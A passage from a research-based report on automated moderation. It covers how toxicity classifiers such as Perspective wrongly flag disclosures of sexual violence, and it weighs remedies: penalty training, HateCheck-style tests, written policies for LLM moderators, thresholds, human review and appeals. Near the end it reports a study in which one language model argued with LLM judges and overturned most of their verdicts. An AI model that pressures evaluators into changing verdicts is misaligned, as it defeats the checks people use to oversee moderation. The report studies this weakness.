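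The choice of versions probably doesn't explain most of that drop. In a smaller test with three versions of each text, choosing between them with the formula gave 28 percent, while skipping that step gave 26 percent. Most of the improvement came from a method that steers the rewriting model away from words favoured by a model trained on hate speech. But the full system chose from a wider range of versions, so Detoxify may have had more influence there. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on automatic measures and that rewriting can weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity. Losing that intensity would seriously change a survivor's account.

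*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) avoids specialised toxicity classifiers by prompting a general language model to rewrite toxic text. The resulting data then depends on what the rewriting model treats as toxic, rather than on one classifier's scores.

### Perspective as both target and yardstick

Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers made Perspective's errors hard to detect by using it in the same work to label training data, filter that data and then evaluate the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly gives high scores to harmless text about rape, filtering removes much of that text, and the model learns to write less about the subject. Perspective then flags fewer of the model's outputs, so the error makes the filtering look more successful.

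The DeepMind study partly followed this pattern. Welbl and colleagues filtered the training data with Perspective because it most closely matched the score they planned to report, but they also paid people to read the outputs and so discovered the false positives.

It is less certain how much this circular use distorted the field as a whole. Hartmann and colleagues say that their evidence of distortion is qualitative, and that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about the tool. Perspective's closed competitors could have worse faults.

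Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without giving users a way to keep an older version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which other researchers rescored the openings in RealToxicityPrompts. About 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49 percent. Rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. Someone comparing a model scored in 2020 with one scored three years later could therefore mistake a change in Perspective for an improvement in the models.

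After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to score the same texts again to check for such changes. Hartmann and colleagues have published an archive of its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive contains record numbers instead of the texts, so researchers must obtain the original datasets, and some of the posts may no longer be available. Where the texts survive, researchers could still find harmless comments containing "rape" and see how Perspective scored them. But the archive can't be used to test new models on RealToxicityPrompts, which requires scoring whatever each model writes. A model released in 2027 will need a different classifier, and its result won't be comparable with the 1 percent DeepMind reported in 2021.

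## Ways to reduce these errors and what each costs

Sites and researchers that relied on Perspective now have to choose another classifier and could choose one that makes fewer mistakes on sensitive subjects. Several remedies can reduce these mistakes, but most either let more offensive text through or require people to read more of it.

### Training a classifier to rely less on single words

The crudest remedy is to delete a word that causes false flags from every text before scoring it. The classifier may then stop flagging "A rape victim should not be the one to blame", which becomes "A victim should not be the one to blame", but it may also miss the threat "I'll rape you if you leave", which becomes "I'll you if you leave".

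Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tried a gentler method on 25 words that identify groups, such as "muslim" and "gay". During training, their software estimates how much each listed word raises the score by itself. It swaps the neighbouring words for other plausible ones, compares the score with and without the listed word, and averages the difference over many swaps. Training then minimises

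total penalty = ordinary penalty + α × Σ φ(w)²

where φ(w) is the average difference for the word w, and α sets the strength of the extra penalty. If "rape" were on the list and raised the raw score by 2 whatever stood next to it, it would add 4 to the penalty when α is 1. The classifier can avoid this cost by learning from combinations such as "rape you", because their effect mostly disappears when the neighbouring words change.

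The researchers trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They tested it on other Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the listed words, and assumed the articles weren't hateful.

| Classifier | News articles wrongly flagged | Hateful Gab posts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 22.2% | 66.8% |
| Listed words deleted | 10.2% | 60.1% |
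| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 16.8% | 69.0% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 9.9% | 69.4% |

The strong penalty more than halved the wrong flags on news without reducing the share of hateful posts caught. But precision on the Gab posts fell from 69.9 to 64.3 percent, which implies that the false positive rate there rose from about 9 to about 12 percent.

The penalty also increased the influence of words that weren't on the list. After training with the penalty, "blamed", "accusing" and "punished" were among the 20 words that raised scores most. Kennedy and colleagues welcome this as a sign that the classifier had learned more general features of hate speech. But people use the same words to discuss sexual violence, so if a developer added "rape" to the list, the classifier might still flag the sentence about rape victims, now because of "blame".

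In *Reproducibility Report*, Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiment with mixed results. On the Gab data, the weak penalty again reduced the rate of wrong flags on news, from 29.5 to 25.4 percent. On data from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the strong penalty brought no improvement, although the original study had reported a drop from 7.7 to 4.6 percent. In the original study, the method also made each round of training take almost four times as long.

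### Training on near-identical sentences with opposite labels

A developer can also train a classifier on pairs such as "a rape victim should not be the one to blame" and "a rape victim should be the one to blame". Both sentences contain "rape", "victim" and "blame", so these words don't help to predict the label, and the classifier has to learn what "not" does. Passages added from Wikipedia are easier to classify, because a classifier can recognise them by their style.

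Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, wrote 3,728 short texts of 29 kinds, many of which form contrasts like this. For example, "I love immigrants" is the harmless counterpart of "I hate immigrants". They intended HateCheck for testing, but Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, used part of it to further train BERT classifiers that had already learned from labelled tweets. They left some kinds of text out of this training to see whether it also improved the classifiers on those kinds.

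Accuracy on a kind of text left out of training, such as harmless negation, improved when related kinds were kept, but not when the whole family, such as every text involving negation, was left out. Pairs about immigrants or Muslims would therefore probably not teach a classifier much about disclosures of rape.

The extra training also made the classifiers worse at classifying real tweets. One classifier's estimate of the probability that a tweet containing an anti-gay slur was hateful fell from 98 percent to 0.2 percent. Some of this loss may come from training on the tweets first and HateCheck last, which can erase what a model learned earlier. Mixing the two might work better, but the study didn't test that.

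### Testing each kind of text separately

HateCheck is more useful for its original purpose, testing classifiers. To decide what to test, Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Several complained that software flags people who quote hate speech to criticise it. Five annotators checked every text. The researchers then tested two BERT classifiers and two commercial services. For three of the four, the table shows the share of texts classified correctly.

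| Kind of text | BERT trained on tweets | Perspective, identity attack | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes hate to denounce it | 26.6% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Denounces hate without quoting it | 29.1% | 18.4% | 79.4% |
| Negates a hateful statement | 12.8% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Directly threatens a group | 87.2% | 100% | 4.5% |
| All harmless texts | 36.0% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| All hateful texts | 75.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |

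Perspective flagged nearly every sentence like "No Muslim deserves to die". SiftNinja, Two Hat's moderation service, flagged far fewer of these sentences but missed more than 95 percent of direct threats, even though the researchers counted its mildest warning as a flag. A survivors' forum that chose a classifier only for its low false positive rate could end up with one that, like SiftNinja, misses most direct threats.

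Newer models do much better. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models from Chinese developers on HateCheck in September 2026. The average of each model's accuracy on hateful texts and its accuracy on harmless texts was between 95 and 97 percent, compared with about 69 percent for Perspective in 2020. Of the 173 denunciations that quote hate, Perspective had correctly classified only 27. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the weakest of the new models on this kind of text, correctly classified 146. Its explanations for the other 27 acknowledged that the hateful phrase was a quotation but objected to it anyway. HateCheck has been public for years, so some of the improvement could come from models having seen its texts in training.

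Researchers have also extended HateCheck to other languages. According to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), a multilingual version has 36,582 texts in ten languages. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers Southeast Asian languages that have little training data.

HateCheck labels abuse as hateful only if it targets a protected group, so "I will hurt you" is not labeled hateful. A test that is useful to moderators has to count a rape threat against one woman as offensive, so HateCheck can't simply replace a test on sexual violence. All four models in the 2026 study labeled the same 26 texts differently from HateCheck, and 24 of those texts, such as "She should be killed," were abuse of individuals or of unprotected groups.

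### A test set for sexual violence

A comparable test for sexual violence could start with the kinds of text below. All the examples except the first are invented.

| Kind of text | Example | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Support | A rape victim should not be the one to blame. | Leave it |
| Victim-blaming | A rape victim should be the one to blame. | Flag it |
| Factual report | Police say he threatened to rape her. | Leave it |
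| Disclosure | He said he'd rape me if I left. | Leave it |
| Threat | I'll rape you if you leave. | Flag it |
| Threat posing as condemnation | Rape is terrible, but it's what you'll get if you leave. | Flag it |

Staff at rape crisis centres could say which other kinds of sentence to test, as employees of anti-hate organisations did for HateCheck. Each test sentence should also have a version about another crime, such as robbery, to show whether the word "rape" caused the flag.

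The results need a separate error rate for each kind of text, because an overall rate could hide a high error rate on disclosures. With 200 varied sentences of each kind, an error rate of 10 percent would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

People who edit a sentence to reverse its meaning should check its label afterwards. Wang and Song also tested their models on film reviews that crowdworkers had minimally edited to change the verdict. All four models misclassified 6.8 percent of the reviews edited from negative to positive, at least about twice the rate for any other group. The models' explanations pointed to leftover criticism or sarcasm, so some of the labels may be wrong. Röttger and colleagues dropped texts on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the label, and left out humour because people disagree about when it is hateful. By that standard, the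 joke about an exam wouldn't belong in the test.

Short invented sentences make it easy to find the cause of an error, but survivors write longer, messier posts. The test should include real accounts from people who have agreed to share them. Keeping some of the texts private would prevent developers from training on them. Even then, as Röttger and colleagues say of HateCheck, a good result would show only that a classifier lacks the weaknesses the test looks for.

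### Applying a written policy

For a language model that applies a written policy, a developer can state the difference between a disclosure and a threat in words. A policy on sexual violence might read:

- Flag text that threatens or encourages sexual violence, or that mocks or blames victims.
- Don't flag reports, disclosures, quotations or discussion just because they name a crime or describe it in detail.
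- Flag a threat even if the writer condemns rape in the same post.
- If the writer's intention is unclear, send the post to a person.

Small differences in a policy's wording can change which posts a model removes. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) includes a strict sample policy that requires a model to remove slurs and derogatory language "regardless of intent". A model that removed a survivor's post for quoting her attacker's insults would be following that policy correctly. The study's permissive policy removes only text that explicitly dehumanises people based on protected characteristics, so a rape threat against one woman might stay up. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) finds a similar gap in the hate speech policy for Google's ShieldGemma, which lists racial slurs as a violation but doesn't make clear whether that includes friendly use within a group.

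Explicit exceptions can help. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) required models to quote the rules behind their decisions. One quoted rule allows "content that involves violence without glorifying real-world harm", and a disclosure of rape would fit that exception.

But a model with the right rule can still misapply it. Wang and Song's HateCheck experiment compared sentences that differed only in the group they named. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. GLM-5.3-Flash classified "I really am just going to murder that woman" as exaggerated frustration, but recognised the same words about a trans person as a threat. Classifiers can therefore wrongly flag what women write about violence and also miss threats against them.

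Adding HateCheck's definition, which names sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the gaps only to 6.7 and 2.6 points, and the reductions could be due to chance. The definition doesn't name immigrants, and Hy4 then missed 13 hateful statements about them that it had caught before. Its stated reason was that immigrants weren't on the list. A policy on sexual violence could fail in the same way if it listed only some forms of abuse.

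Earlier tests of definitions also had mixed results. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) gave three smaller models definitions with different amounts of detail. More detail sometimes reduced missed hate speech and sometimes reduced false positives, but the effect varied between models and datasets.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard returns its reasoning along with its decision, so a moderator can look for the misunderstanding behind a wrong flag, though OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content. In one internal test, the model applied several policies to each text and was counted as correct only if it got all of them right. The larger version was correct on 46.3 percent of texts, slightly ahead of GPT-5's 43.2 percent. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. If there were five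 policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each policy would get about the same result.

The larger version reached F1 scores of 82.9 and 79.3 on two public datasets. *PAM* (2025) reports that the smaller version averaged 0.81 over seven safety benchmarks, with scores from 0.69 to 0.93. None of these figures separates disclosures of sexual violence from other content.

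OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than a reasoning model, and that reasoning about every post is slow and takes a lot of computing power. In areas such as self-harm, the company uses a small, fast classifier to pick out relevant text, which a reasoning model then judges. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of total computing power.

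This arrangement suits posts about sexual violence fairly well. The fast classifier can flag every post that mentions rape, and the reasoning model can release the disclosures. But the reasoning model never receives posts that the fast classifier misses, such as a victim-blaming comment that doesn't mention rape.

Smaller models can reduce the cost. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 9 billion parameters that runs on a single consumer graphics card. On a more powerful card, it classifies a post in less than a fifth of a second. The researchers trained it on contradictory examples so that it would learn to interpret a policy instead of memorising one. In their tests, it was at least as accurate as models about a hundred times its size in seven areas, including threats, harassment and sexual content. A survivors' forum could run such a model itself and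 avoid sending private posts to an outside company.

### Abuse that poses as condemnation

Classifiers that score a text's subject, stance and offensiveness separately could let a site put a warning on a disclosure but remove a threat. Separating topical pages from toxic ones applies part of this approach to training data. The main objection is that abusers can imitate an acceptable stance.

Zhang and colleagues' formula for harmful intent has this weakness because it subtracts the score for criticism from the score for supporting harm. In an invented example, a plain threat scores 8 for supporting harm and 0 for criticism. If the writer adds "Rape is terrible, but" and the criticism score rises to 6, the difference falls from 8 to 2, which is low enough for the threat to pass.

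A better rule would flag a direct threat even if the post condemns violence elsewhere. That would stop the most obvious trick, which is adding condemnation to hide a threat, but the classifier would have to distinguish quoted threats from direct ones, or it would again flag survivors who quote threats. Insincere questions and false expressions of sympathy are even harder to detect, and some will pass any filter that allows genuine disclosures.

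### Choosing between missed threats and wrongly flagged disclosures

With a higher threshold, the classifier flags fewer disclosures but misses more threats. The table describes an imaginary site that receives 2,000 disclosures and 50 rape threats in a month. In the last row, people review every post above the threshold and make the right decision 95 percent of the time.

| Rule | Threats missed | Disclosures wrongly removed |
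|---|---|---|
| Remove posts scoring above 0.5 | 2 | 900 |
| Remove posts scoring above 0.7 | 5 | 500 |
| Remove posts scoring above 0.9 | 15 | 100 |
| Review posts scoring above 0.5 | About 4 | 45 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lets through 3 more threats but keeps 400 more disclosures from being wrongly removed, or about 133 for each additional threat. Raising it again to 0.9 saves only 40 disclosures for each additional threat. If the site has no reviewers, the best threshold depends on how many wrongly removed disclosures its operators consider as harmful as one missed threat. It is 0.9 if that number is below 40, 0.7 if it is between 40 and 133, and 0.5 if it is above 133.

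Communities can reasonably choose different thresholds. Moderators of a public comment section where strangers threaten one another may prefer a low one. If a closed survivors' forum had the same number of disclosures but only 5 threats, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 would let through one more threat and flag 400 fewer disclosures. But that one threat could do great harm where members expect to be safe, so the forum's moderators might still want a person to check posts.

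### Sending uncertain posts to people

Human review gives the best balance in the example, but people have to read 948 posts about rape, and writers have to wait for a decision. The assumed 95 percent accuracy may also be too high, since several rounds of reviewers wrongly removed the two videos of harassment on buses.

A site could save time by having people review only the posts on which the classifier has low confidence. Language models can give confidence scores, but some models' scores are unreliable. Wang and Song found that 84 percent of MiniMax's mistakes came with a confidence of 0.9 or more, so a site that reviewed only the model's less confident decisions would miss most of its mistakes. GLM and DeepSeek were much more likely to give low scores when they were wrong.

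Sites can also compare the verdicts of several models. *Jagged Judges* found that disagreement among models was the best inexpensive sign that a verdict would change under pressure. But models can agree and be wrong. The four models in the HateCheck study shared 26 errors, when about 3 would be expected if their errors were independent. If the models all associate "rape" with offence, they may all flag a disclosure, and no person will see it if only disagreements are reviewed. Sites should therefore check a random sample of the posts on which the models agree.

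### Evaluating rewrites

The most direct way to judge a rewriting system is to have people rate whether its rewrites are still offensive. They don't have to rate all of them. If a classifier passes a share p of a system's rewrites, people can rate a random sample of those it passed and another of those it flagged. The share of rewrites that are still offensive is then

r = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where a is the share that people find offensive among the rewrites that passed, and b is the share among those that the classifier flagged. With a SafeScore of 67 percent, a = 10 percent and b = 40 percent, about 20 percent of the rewrites are still offensive. Each system needs its own samples, because the classifier's error rates differ between systems.

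Small samples can reliably detect only large differences between systems. At a SafeScore of about 67 percent, a test on 200 comments has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. Having the same people rate both systems' rewrites of the same comments makes the comparison more precise, but detecting a gap of one or two points would still take far more than 200 comments.

Researchers can also score the rewrites with a second classifier that wasn't used to choose the comments or train the system. If a system has learned to avoid words that only the first classifier flags, its advantage should shrink on the second. This is much cheaper than human rating, but it won't help if both classifiers learned the same word associations from similar comments. Before using either classifier to judge rewrites, researchers could run it on the proposed test set.

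They also need to check that the rewrite keeps the same subject. Software can count how many comments about rape still mention it after rewriting. In the earlier invented comparison, the faithful system would score 100 percent on this measure and the deleting system 50 percent, reversing their SafeScore ranking. But a word count would wrongly penalise a rewrite that replaced "rape" with "sexual assault", and would approve one that dropped "not" from the sentence about rape victims. So people should also judge whether the writer's stance is the same. The results should be kept separate, because a combined score could let a system make up for lost meaning by removing more insults.

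### Letting users adjust filters and appeal

Users can correct some errors themselves. In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) let people adjust a filter on a chatbot's replies. The researchers wanted to help communities that use reclaimed slurs, which toxicity classifiers often flag. The filter scored each reply with Perspective. Replies below 0.35 appeared normally, and those at 0.7 or above stayed hidden whatever the user wanted. For a reply in between, the software named the phrases that had caused the flag, offered to show the reply, and then asked whether to allow similar language in future.

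Thirty volunteers from Google DeepMind talked to the chatbot about identity, once with this adjustable filter and once with a fixed one. Three failed an attention check, leaving 27. They looked at the hidden reply every time they had the choice, and 68 percent of the time they chose to allow such language in future. The adjustable filter was triggered an average of 2.4 times per conversation, compared with 4.8 for the fixed one, and participants rated the chatbot more usable with it (66.8 out of 100, compared with 58.9). But they found it hard to use the controls to change what the chatbot produced. They were also a small group of technology workers, so survivors of sexual violence might respond differently.

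The filter scored phrases of two or three words, so in principle someone could allow "rape victim" without allowing every use of "rape". But it first removed common words, and standard lists of these often include "not", so this step could erase the difference between defending a victim and blaming one.

A person who loosens her own filter accepts the risk of seeing something offensive, but doesn't impose it on anyone else. In *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, Gajewska, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) go further and propose filtering posts according to each user's sensitivities. One survivor could then avoid accounts of rape while another looked for them. The site would have to store those preferences securely, because a record that someone avoids the subject could reveal that she had been assaulted.

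Reader controls don't help a writer whose post the site has deleted. She needs a notice that identifies the passage and the rule, and a way to appeal. Chien and colleagues say users rarely get enough information to understand what they did wrong. York and McSherry's EFF post *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) calls for accountability to keep pace with automation.

Appeals correct only the mistakes that people report. If one in five people whose disclosures were wrongly removed appealed, and every appeal succeeded, four in five of those disclosures would still be missing. An appeal can also require a survivor to explain her assault again to a stranger. For both reasons, sites can't rely on appeals to make up for a high false positive rate.

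Having a language model decide appeals would be faster, but it could reward persistence. In *Jagged Judges*, a language model argued with the models acting as judges for up to ten turns and changed between 62 and 91 percent of their verdicts, depending on the task. Models were likely to be unsure about these examples, but the same is true of many appeals. A site that let users argue with the model might restore more disclosures, but also more threats from people willing to keep arguing.
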